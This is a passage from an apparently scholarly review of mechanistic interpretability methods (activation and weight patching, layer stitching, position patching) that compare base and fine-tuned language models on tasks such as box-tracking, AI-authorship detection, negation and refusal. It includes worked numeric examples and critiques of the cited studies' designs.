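Patching can work from one model to the other but fail in reverse. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) patched states from true statements into runs on false ones to see whether the recipient model would judge the false statement true. States from a base model almost always worked in its post-trained version, but states from the post-trained version often failed in the base model. They concluded that the post-trained models could still use the old representations of facts but had also developed new ones. Refusal showed the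 opposite pattern. A direction associated with refusal in the post-trained model worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had limited effect in the post-trained one.

### Keeping track of objects in boxes

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to explain why training on arithmetic improved a seemingly unrelated skill. Their prompts described seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F...") and then asked what was in one of them. Llama-7B answered 66% of these prompts correctly, compared with 82% for two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA, and FLoat-7B was trained on the same data without it.

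Before the models were compared, a search of Llama-7B found 72 attention heads that could perform the task almost alone. Replacing every other head's output with its average left accuracy at 66%. The same 72 heads reached 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, both higher than the whole base model's accuracy. Fine-tuning had therefore improved an existing mechanism. It had also enlarged it, since a separate search in each fine-tuned model found 175 relevant heads.

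Some heads in this mechanism locate the requested object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group retrieves the object. Prakash and colleagues patched each group's output from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that pass on the position raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, and patching those that retrieve the object raised it to the fine-tuned models' level.

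The second result shows that the improvement reaches the answer through the fetching heads, but it does not show that fine-tuning improved those heads. They act directly on the model's output and depend on position information from earlier heads, so their activations include any improvement made upstream. The success of the position patch suggests that at least part of the improvement arose upstream. The study also tested only one task and patched only from the fine-tuned models into the base model.

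### Where an effect is carried and where it is produced

The argument for weight patching starts from this ambiguity. Let $o(\theta, z)$ be the output of a component with weights $\theta$ and input $z$. If $F$ marks the fine-tuned model and $B$ the base model, an activation patch changes the component's output by

$$o(\theta_F, z_F) - o(\theta_B, z_B) = \underbrace{o(\theta_F, z_B) - o(\theta_B, z_B)}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{o(\theta_F, z_F) - o(\theta_F, z_B)}_{\text{changed input}}.$$

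Weight patching, which copies the component's weights instead of its activations, produces only the first term. If the effect comes entirely from the second term, other components produce it and this component only passes it on.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on six kinds of instruction, such as writing only in English capital letters or avoiding commas. Their main experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and they repeated some on models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. For each instruction, they averaged the difference between the tuned model's states with and without the instruction to get a direction associated with following it. They scored each patch by how far it moved the base model's state towards that direction.

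On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected individual neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the selected heads greatly reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of that performance. The early neurons had a large effect in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons produce the signal and middle-layer heads collect and pass it on.

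The neurons traced as supplying the heads found by activation patching partly overlapped with the neurons found by weight patching. For the capital-letters task, the overlap was 78% for the best-matching head and 51% on average over 20 heads. Over all six tasks, the average was about 35%. Some overlap is built into the method, because both rankings are computed by multiplying the same weight changes by closely related gradients.

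Other features of the design favour early neurons. Components in the first layer receive almost the same input in both models, so their transplanted weights behave nearly as they do in the tuned model. Later components receive the base model's states, and their weights may look unimportant because they need an input that only the tuned model provides. Sun and colleagues also transplanted all of a neuron's weights but only some of a head's, because several heads can share the rest. Their results are good evidence that some early neurons help produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that attention heads do not.

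Weight patching is also slow. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours in the 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days in the 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient-based approximation took less than 30 seconds in either model, but its 1,000 highest-ranked neurons overlapped with the exact method's by 80% in the smaller model and only 49% in the larger one.

### Crossing lower and upper layers

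Zhou separates changed weights from changed inputs for whole blocks of layers. The lower layers of either model supply a state $U$, and the upper layers $L$ of either model process it, which gives four combinations. Both models write from the same prompt until their most likely next tokens differ. At that point, Zhou measures

$$Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-),$$

where $t^+$ is the fine-tuned model's token and $t^-$ the base model's. The effect of replacing the base model's upper layers with the fine-tuned ones is

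$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_F)-Y(U_B,L_B), \qquad \Delta_F = Y(U_F,L_F)-Y(U_F,L_B),$$

depending on which model supplies the state. The difference $C = \Delta_F - \Delta_B$ is positive when the fine-tuned upper layers work better with a state from their own lower layers.

| Fine-tuned model | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_F$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

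The upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, are as effective with the base model's state as with their own. The upper layers of the instruction-tuned models lose about two thirds of their effect when given the base model's state. Replacing the upper layers only inside the fine-tuned model would not reveal this difference, because the effects would be large for both OpenMath2 and the instruction-tuned models.

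Rearranging the terms connects $C$ to the two directions of patching:

$$C = \big[Y(U_F,L_F)-Y(U_B,L_F)\big] - \big[Y(U_F,L_B)-Y(U_B,L_B)\big].$$

The first bracket is the fall in the score when the fine-tuned model receives the base model's state. The second is the rise when the base model receives the fine-tuned state. A positive $C$ means that having the fine-tuned state instead of the base state raises the score more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. For the instruction-tuned models, a weak effect in the base model could arise partly because its upper layers cannot make full use of the fine-tuned state.

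Zhou also tested whether the way a model learns a behaviour affects this dependence. Two fine-tuned models learned to give identical answers in one of four formats. One learned to follow format requests in ordinary language, and the other learned to follow made-up codes such as "::DAX::". Learning the codes raised $C$ by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the change was positive in all six pairs of training runs. A plausible explanation is that the base model's lower layers already recognise a request for a format in ordinary language but not the code. However, $C$ was still negative in two of the three Llama models that learned codes, so the result concerns a change in dependence, not its absolute level.

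### Single layers, combined effects and metrics

*Alignment is Localized* claims that a small group of middle layers contains the effect of preference training. The study compares Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected by human annotators. For each of the 16 layers, it replaces the base model's hidden states with those of the tuned model and measures the change in the log-probability gap between the two responses. Patches in the middle layers increased this gap most, while those in early and late layers had little effect. Patching the base model's states into the tuned model also changed little. A regression on how far each layer's activations had moved gave a non-zero weight only to layer 8.

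The extreme-cut check casts doubt on this conclusion. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream at every position, patching the last layer should give almost the tuned model's own gap. A negligible effect there would mean that the two intact models barely differ on this measure, so the large effect in the middle layers would be an overshoot. If the patch replaces only part of the state, the result depends on which part. The study does not report the intact tuned model's gap, which would help decide between these explanations and is also needed to calculate a transfer share.

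The metric adds to the uncertainty because the study computes the gap from log-probabilities summed over each response's tokens, without correcting for length. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 180, and a damaging patch lowers every token's log-probability by 2. The gap then grows by 160 in favour of the preferred response, although the model has learned nothing about preferences. The study reports a mean of about 160 at layer 9, so such damage could matter if the responses differ in length. Its controls, noise patches and patches from the base model into itself, had almost no effect on the gap. But a self-patch should do nothing by design, and the gap can miss damage that affects both responses equally.

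Other details are hard to reconcile. The regression weight for layer 8 is negative, so larger changes in its activations predicted smaller gains. According to the text, four components of the tuned activations reproduce nearly the full effect with about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. The study calls the tuned model preference-trained in some places but describes its training as supervised fine-tuning in another.

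The effect of patching several layers together is not necessarily the sum of their individual effects. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, swapping the attention patterns of one layer transferred 68% of the difference between two checkpoints in one direction and 64% in the other. Swapping several middle layers along with it raised these shares to 88% and 89%. Swapping three other layers, labelled "readers" in the study, moved one model family away from the donor (−29% and −27%) and another towards it (53% and 52%). Laubrock, who patched base and fine-tuned states at 12 layers in both directions, notes that testing only two layers can miss an effect confined to others. Researchers who map single-layer effects should therefore also patch several layers together.

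Zhou's results show how much the choice of metric can matter. Using only the logit of the correct token, without subtracting a competitor's, reduced the measured effect of learning codes from 5.56 to 2.15 in Qwen3-4B but barely changed it in Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned models, replacing the upper layers after a base state with the fine-tuned model's changed the most likely token in 49% of cases, but fewer than half of these changes (22% of all cases) produced the fine-tuned model's token.

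### How far the results generalise

None of these studies compares models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most use models with 1 to 13 billion. *Alignment is Localized* uses only one pair of models and 80 examples, and Prakash and colleagues' result comes from a single task. Zhou found a positive $C$ in all five instruction-tuned families, at every boundary tested from 40% of the network's depth to the final layer. But $C$ varied considerably among seven fine-tuned versions of one base model, from −0.54 to +2.20 logits.

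The training procedure can also change the conclusion for a single behaviour. Loos and Eberle used different learning rates to fine-tune Qwen2.5 to answer in German. At their standard rate, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it received the base model's prompt cache. At a rate 20 times higher, it still answered in German 86% of the time. Updating all the weights had a similar effect at lower rates, and at the highest rate tested, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model answer in German only 21% of the time.

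The same could happen with a model trained to refuse questions about picking locks. After light fine-tuning, its refusal might depend mainly on how it processes the prompt, so its prompt cache alone could make the base model refuse. After heavier fine-tuning, it might refuse even when given the base model's cache. Without patching, both fine-tuned versions would give the same answer.

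## Separating what a model represents from how it reads it out

Two models can give different answers because they represent the input differently, or because they represent it alike but use the representation differently. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version both represent the fact that advice on picking locks could help a burglar, but only the fine-tuned version uses this information to refuse. The models then differ in their readout. If only the fine-tuned version represented the possible harm, they would differ in what they represent.

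Stitching treats the layers below the cut as representation and the layers above it as readout. If fine-tuning changed only the readout, a stitched model should therefore answer like whichever model supplied its upper layers. This division is crude in a transformer because, when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, the question's token positions start receiving information from the text in the first layers. A cut after layer 8 therefore moves eight layers of readout along with eight layers of encoding.

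Patching can instead separate encoding from readout by position. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the states at the text's positions contain nothing about a question that comes later, and information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after it. An experimenter can exchange only the text states to test for a difference in encoding, or only the states after the text to test for a difference in readout. Laubrock used both methods on judgments with a known right answer.

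### Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

Laubrock asked six base language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. A model's score for a text was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options.

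The measure of success, $d'$, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a judge's ability to tell two things apart from a bias towards one answer:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}).$$

Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 is chance level. An AUC of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of about 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1, which means that human texts tend to score higher than AI texts. A perfect ranking would give an infinite $d'$, so Laubrock caps the AUC at a level that depends on the number of texts. For the textbook summaries, this limits $d'$ to 3.73.

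A bias cannot make $d'$ negative, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a case of almost pure bias. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the model's own scores already had an AUC of 0.89, or a $d'$ of 1.7. All of these scores lay on the "yes" side of the threshold, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

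A negative $d'$ needs another explanation, such as a readout that uses the right information with the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a similar reversal in 15 combinations of model and concept. In each, a direction in activation space identified the concept well, but adding it to the activations pushed the model's behaviour the opposite way.

Laubrock's probes, applied at two thirds of each network's depth, reached a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' own scores were mostly near zero and often below it. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on the chats and Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Post-training lowered $d'$ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average over the six model families, but only 8 of the 18 showed a decrease with all three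 prompt wordings that Laubrock tried.

The models failed to use fairly ordinary information, since a classifier based on word frequencies did better on the chats than the typical probe, with a $d'$ of 1.73. The useful cues also differed between kinds of text. Probes trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of about −0.5. A model could therefore score below chance on the chats by applying cues that work for news, without inverting any general signal of authorship.

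In 23 of 36 conditions, the model also gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Most of the differences Laubrock traced through the network are therefore in how strongly the model preferred an answer, and many would not have changed the answer it gave.

### Stitching by depth

The developers of Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, nearly all of the decline occurred in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Laubrock stitched each model's base and fine-tuned checkpoints together without a map, which is possible because the two checkpoints share their pretraining. The table shows the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers.

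| Layers 1 to 8 | Layers 9 to 32 | $d'$ on the textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
| base | base | +0.43 |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| base | fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| fine-tuned | base | −0.50 |

The decline in $d'$ came from the lower layers. Replacing the base model's upper layers with fine-tuned ones raised $d'$ by 0.16 when the lower layers came from the base model and by 0.46 when they came from the fine-tuned one. The smaller gain may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the +0.59 runs from 0.41 to 0.80, but the upper layers clearly did not cause the decline.

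OLMo 2 gave a similar result. Fine-tuning lowered its $d'$ from −0.12 to −0.50, and putting six fine-tuned layers under base layers produced nearly the whole drop (−0.48). Putting sixteen base layers under fine-tuned ones reversed the drop (−0.01).

The results on the chats supported only half of this explanation. Eight base layers again restored Apertus to about the base model's level. But eight fine-tuned layers under base layers gave −0.31, which is close to the base model's −0.23 and far from the fine-tuned model's −0.73. The effect appeared only with 16 fine-tuned layers.

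Fine-tuning can also act later. *ParaBridge* (2026) compares a speech model with a version tuned to respond to how something is said as well as to the words. The CKA between the two stayed above 0.998 until the last 2 of 48 layers. Patching the tuned model's state into the base model at middle layers barely changed the next-token probabilities (a KL divergence of at most 0.0011), but patching just below the output changed them considerably (1.10). However, the patch inserted an average over all positions. At the input, the same procedure gave a divergence of 8.19 because it overrode the whole context, so part of the effect near the output could come from the averaging.

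### Hybrids outside the range of both parents

Both Apertus hybrids in the table lie outside the range of the two intact models. Their transfer shares are 134% with the base model as donor and 198% with the fine-tuned model as donor. A hybrid with a single fine-tuned layer under 31 base layers scored +0.73, better than either intact model. Laubrock scored 18 hybrids of each model on these summaries, and six of those built from Apertus and four of those built from OLMo 2 fell reliably outside the range of the two intact models.

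Shares this far above 100% mean that some of the effect must come from the combination of layers. Zhou found that the upper layers of instruction-tuned models worked better with their own lower layers, which suggests one way this can happen. The hybrid that scored −0.50 also gave the two answer words a combined probability of only 39%, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the fine-tuned one. It may have been worse at answering in the requested form as well as at judging authorship. Perplexity did not reveal the problem, since every Apertus hybrid scored between 6.0 and 6.7.

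Laubrock tested whether stitching disturbs judgments in general by running the same hybrids on a control task, which was to judge whether statements about diverse facts were true. Fine-tuning had changed these judgments little (from 1.37 to 1.60 in Apertus and from 1.78 to 1.74 in OLMo 2). Only 1 of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside its parents' range, and the largest deviation was 0.08, compared with 0.46 on the textbook summaries.

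Laubrock nevertheless considers this control inadequate because it differs from the textbook task in two ways. Fine-tuning left it almost unchanged, and the models were good at it. Near chance, the scores of the two classes almost coincide, so a small disturbance can reorder the texts, and overshooting may be typical of any judgment the models make badly. A suitable control would be a judgment that is near chance in both checkpoints and unchanged by fine-tuning. Laubrock did not run one, so the cause of the overshoot remains unresolved.

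### Patching by position

The stitching results show that the early layers contain weights sufficient to transfer the difference to the other model. To find where in the prompt those weights act, Laubrock swapped states after layer 16 at selected positions. The default prompt consisted of an instruction naming the two options, then the text, then the question and an answer cue.

| Recipient and donor | No exchange | Text states exchanged | States after the text exchanged |
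|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base ← fine-tuned | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned ← base | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.41 |
| OLMo 2, base ← fine-tuned | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned ← base | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | +0.04 |

The ranges for OLMo 2 cover all 12 layers that Laubrock later tested. At layer 16, exchanging the text states had almost no effect in either model, but exchanging the states after the text transferred the whole difference or more. Three of the four results in the last column go past the donor's own value, so position patches produce hybrid effects too.

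On the chats, by contrast, fine-tuning had improved OLMo 2 from −0.07 to +0.38. Patching in the fine-tuned states after the text raised the base model to +0.34, so these positions carried the change whether it was a gain or a loss. Laubrock attributes most of the effect to the answer cue rather than the question. But in the example given, patching in fine-tuned states at the question tokens alone moved the Apertus base model from −0.23 to −0.46, nearly half way to the fine-tuned model.

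Laubrock also placed the question before the text, so that the model processed the text with the question already in context. Exchanging the text states after layer 16 still changed $d'$ by at most 0.12. Exchanging the states after the text, where only the answer cue now remained, transferred the whole difference in one of four cases and 42 to 49% in the other three. The effects of exchanging each group of positions separately did not add up to the effect of exchanging all of them together.

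### Why text states can matter without an effect at layer 16

By layer 16, the later positions already contain information from the recipient's own text states at every lower layer, and the patch does not remove it. The result therefore does not show that fine-tuning left the encoding of the text unchanged.

A constructed example shows how misleading the result can be. A model has four layers, one text position and one later position, and each position holds a single number that starts at 0. In every layer, the later position adds to its own number whatever the text position held before that layer, and the model's answer is the later position's final number. In the donor, each layer also adds 1 to the text position's number. In the recipient, it adds nothing. The donor's answer is $0+1+2+3=6$ and the recipient's is 0. The two models have the same readout, so the whole difference comes from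 how they encode the text. Patching from the donor into the recipient gives these transfer shares:

| State exchanged | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text position | 50% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Later position | 0% | 17% | 50% | 100% |

Patching the text state after the last layer transfers nothing, while patching the later state there transfers everything, even though the models differ only in how they encode the text. Patching the text state early also understates the text's role, because the recipient's layers do not add what the donor's later layers would have added. No single patch of the text state transfers more than 67%, and this maximum falls towards 50% as the number of layers increases.

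Testing multiple layers helps because a difference in encoding should usually show up at some depth. Laubrock repeated the exchange on the textbook summaries at 12 layers from 2 to 32. In Apertus, the fine-tuned text states transferred 22 to 46% of the difference to the base model at layers 2 to 12, and the base model's text states transferred 30 to 64% in the other direction at layers 4 to 12. Neither had any effect from layer 14 onward. This resembles the constructed example, so the shares may understate how much the change in Apertus's encoding of the text contributed.

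In OLMo 2, patching the hidden states at the text's positions transferred none of the difference between the models at any of the 12 layers tested. This is much better evidence that the encoding is unchanged than the result at layer 16 alone. In the lower layers, the difference was spread over other positions. At layers 6 to 10, patching the states at the instruction before the text transferred 34 to 48% of the difference to the base model, about as much as patching those at the positions after the text. From layer 12 onward, the positions after the text carried the difference.

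Exchanging the text states at all layers up to a given depth would give a cleaner test, because later positions could never draw on the recipient's version of those states. Laubrock notes this but did not run the test. Loos and Eberle come close by exchanging the key-value cache, which covers every layer. In their experiments, extending the exchange to the user's own text mostly made little difference to the recipient's predictions.

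Another option is to exchange weights at chosen positions. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. They ran each base model with the fine-tuned weights at only some positions, so that later positions could draw on the fine-tuned encoding in every layer. Using these weights at the first actor's name tests the encoding, and using them at the last position tests the readout. Using them at both positions nearly restored the fine-tuned model's ability to name the second actor, while using them everywhere except those two positions gave near-zero accuracy. For some models and sentences, either position alone was enough. A change in encoding and a change in readout can therefore be redundant, in which case removing only one would have little effect.

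### Repairing the reading of "not"

Because the German texts are confidential or protected by copyright, Laubrock repeated the analysis on a public set of 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here fine-tuning improved the answers. Probes identified the true statements perfectly in all six base models, but the OLMo 2 base model's own scores had a $d'$ of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's were inverted, at −0.88. Fine-tuning raised these to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest possible value. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, needed no such correction.

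Fine-tuning changed the states at the last position in a way that a probe with perfect results before and after could not detect, so those results do not establish that only the readout changed. A second probe, trained on statements without "not" and applied to negated ones, revealed the change. In the base models it ranked the negated statements the wrong way round (−1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus), probably because its direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together. A probe trained the same way on the fine-tuned models ranked them correctly (+0.69 and +3.05). *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the general point that one successful probe is compatible with quite different representations.

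Stitching located the repair in the middle layers. Both fine-tuned models kept it when their bottom 8 layers came from the base model but lost it when the bottom 16 did, falling to 0.38 in OLMo 2 and −0.94 in Apertus. Laubrock then added two Gemma 3 models and used patching to find where in the prompt the repair was at each depth. The table gives the shares transferred from the fine-tuned or post-trained model to the base model on 100 pairs of statements.

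| Model | Largest share from the statement's own states | Depth at which the states after the statement carry nearly all of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% (layer 12 of 32) | layer 16 (97%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% (layer 12 of 48) | layer 20 (100%) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% (layer 14 of 32) | layer 10 (96%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% (layer 11 of 34) | layer 20 (97%) |

OLMo 2 closely follows the pattern of the constructed example. The share of the repair from its statement states fell from 82% at layer 12 to 33% at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20, while the share from the later positions rose. An experimenter who patched only at layer 20 would have attributed the whole repair to the readout. At layer 12, the base model's upper layers could use the fine-tuned model's statement states correctly, so the fault was in the base model's encoding and its readout was largely adequate.

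The default prompt asked the question before giving the statement, so the new encoding might have depended on knowing the task. Laubrock therefore repeated the sweep with the statement first. In OLMo 2, the hidden states from the statement still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how this model encodes a negated statement regardless of the question. In Apertus, these states transferred none of the repair, and at some layers they made the base model's answers worse.

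In Gemma 3 4B, patching the post-trained model's statement states into the base model produced at most 19% of the repair, but patching the base model's statement states into the post-trained model removed nearly all of it, lowering $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The new encoding was therefore necessary for the repair but far from sufficient, as one would expect if post-training had changed both the encoding and the readout.

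At layer 16 of Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% of the repair. The positions after the statement transferred only 9%, and the statement itself did not carry most of the repair.

These results have two weaknesses. The Gemma 3 base models placed only 19% and 26% of their probability on the two answer words. The fine-tuned Apertus and the post-trained Gemma 3 12B were at the highest measurable $d'$, so a patch could have disturbed them somewhat with no visible effect.

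### Training a new readout

Laubrock also tried to change the readout. He trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and trained some of them on an additional 1,994 judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. The labels were correct in one version and random in another. The table gives $d'$ averaged over three training runs.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
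|---|---|---|
| News texts held out from training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse on the chats. Probes for authorship did about as well on the chats after training as before ($d'$ of 1.32 and 1.42), so the information had not disappeared. To test whether the answers now followed cues from the news, Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The probe ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with the answers of the models trained on random labels. Training had apparently taught the models to use a signal that the base model already contained, and they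 also used it on the chats, where it is misleading.

Adding a task about the topic of the same news texts left the authorship judgments almost unchanged, so practice at judging texts does not explain the result. But Laubrock did not stitch or patch these models, so the claim that their encoding of the texts stayed the same rests on probes, which had missed a change in the case of the negated statements. Training on the conversations alone also did not reproduce the decline that official fine-tuning had caused. The study therefore shows that labels can redirect a readout, but it does not identify what misdirected the readout in the released models.

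### Limits of the evidence

Laubrock's paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody outside the project can rerun its main task because the chats, newspaper segments and textbook summaries are not available. The negated statements and the code are public. The evidence for localising the authorship effect comes from two models, and the layer sweep used one collection of texts. A third task, spotting fake hotel reviews, gave unclear results. Post-training changed $d'$ by at most 0.44 on that task, and the positions after the review accounted for the change in two of the four directions tested.

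Model size may matter most for the gap between what probes recover and what a model answers. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the two in 16 models. On questions about a word's last letter, the probe's advantage in accuracy fell from 42 percentage points in the smallest models to 1 point in the largest, although part of the gap in small models may reflect trouble with the answer format. Laubrock's own pilot study with commercial models is consistent with this. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked the chat messages below chance (AUCs of 0.20 to 0.34), while Claude Opus 4.6's ranked them well above chance (AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90). Yet Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 16% of the messages AI-written, although most of them were. Villuri and colleagues corrected this kind of error by moving a threshold.

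## Tracing a disagreement on a single input

The $d'$ values in the previous section measure how a model ranks hundreds of texts, so they cannot explain why two models disagree about one of them. Suppose someone locked out of their own shed asks how to open the padlock. The base model explains how, and the fine-tuned model refuses. To find out why, an engineer has to trace this refusal, because the average effect of a transplant over many requests can differ from its effect on this one.

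### Cancellation in averages

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a single model works. The researcher replaces the model's internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the average loss stays the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two small examples of averages that hide large changes.

In the simpler example, a model should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. A researcher wrongly hypothesizes that it outputs the second bit. The first bit would then be irrelevant, so the researcher replaces it with a random bit. The model is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis passes the test.

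In the other example, a model adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last entry.

| Random replacement of the last entry | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| no change | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

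The error changes in half the cases, but the average error stays the same. Checking individual cases would have shown that the hypothesis was false. The changes are more likely to cancel out when a model performs poorly, because its errors are then large enough to shrink on some inputs while they grow on others.

The mean transfer share can hide how a transplant between two models affects individual inputs. If the transplant moves the recipient's margin all the way to the donor's on half the inputs and equally far in the opposite direction on the other half, the mean share is 0. If it moves the margin twice the distance to the donor's on half the inputs and not at all on the rest, the mean share is 100%, although half the answers have not changed.

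In real models, new errors and new correct answers can almost cancel out. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, reduced the numerical precision of reward models, which score answers so that a developer can choose between them. In one model, 119 of 2,985 choices changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressing language models changed their accuracy by at most about 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

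Predictive churn is the fraction of inputs on which two models disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) illustrates that models with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn can never exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, which is 19% in this example. Finding the inputs on which two models disagree therefore requires comparing their answers input by input.

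### A sweep for each disagreement

The procedure below traces each disagreement separately. It is a proposed combination of existing techniques, not an established method. It assumes two models with $L$ layers each that can exchange states without a map.

1. Run both models on the same inputs and collect the disagreement set. For each input, note the donor's answer $a$ and the recipient's answer $b$.
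2. For every layer, replace the recipient's whole residual stream after that layer with the donor's. Then swap the two models' roles and repeat.
3. Record whether each output is $a$, $b$ or a third answer.
4. Record the margin, $\mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(b)$, which is positive when the patched model prefers the donor's answer to the recipient's.
5. Find the layer from which the switch persists:

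$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{the output is } a \text{ for patches after every layer } j \ge k\}.$$

6. Around that layer, repeat the patch with fewer positions or with single components.

The persistence rule excludes brief switches that later layers undo. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applies the same rule to points in a written calculation instead of layers. The models' answers were often correct before the reasoning began but then became unreliable. Halfway through the reasoning, the answer was correct and stayed correct in at most 18.8% of runs for any combination of models.

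If the output weights match, a patch after the last layer always gives the donor's answer, so $k^* = L$ means no earlier patch produced a lasting switch. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which patches selected cases within one model, omits the final block for a similar reason.

The individual steps have precedents. *Alignment is Localized* and Laubrock exchanged states between two models layer by layer, but scored the results over sets of inputs rather than individually. Studies of single models come closer to scoring each input. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) counts the examples whose top answer changes, separately for each direction of patching. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines cases where the labels in a prompt's examples override the meaning of the item to classify, and reports that patching had a positive effect on 99.7% of items.

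### One request through six layers

In this invented example, the base and fine-tuned models each have six layers. The base model's reply to the padlock request begins with "Sure", and the fine-tuned model's begins with "Sorry". For both patching directions, the margin is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", so a positive margin always means the model favours refusal.

| Last layer taken from the donor | Fine-tuned state in base model: margin | First word | Base state in fine-tuned model: margin | First word |
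|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (intact recipient) | −3.0 | Sure | +2.4 | Sorry |
| 1 | −2.8 | Sure | +2.2 | Sorry |
| 2 | +0.3 | Sorry | +1.6 | Sorry |
| 3 | −0.4 | Which | +0.9 | Sorry |
| 4 | +1.9 | Sorry | −1.4 | Sure |
| 5 | +2.9 | Sorry | −2.6 | Sure |
| 6 (intact donor) | +2.4 | Sorry | −3.0 | Sure |

The switch persists from layer 4 onward in both directions. In each direction, the hybrids in the rows for layers 3 and 4 differ only in which model layer 4 comes from. Replacing the base model's layer 4 with the fine-tuned one changes the reply from "Which" to "Sorry" when the layers below are fine-tuned and those above are from the base model, and from "Sure" to "Sorry" when the arrangement is reversed.

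The disagreement begins before layer 4, since the fine-tuned layers 1 to 3 had already moved the base model's margin from −3.0 to −0.4, nearly half of the total difference of 5.4. These hybrids also do not show whether the fine-tuned layer 4 would be enough by itself, because none of them has base layers both below and above it. Testing that would require transplanting only what layer 4 adds to the stream, or only its weights.

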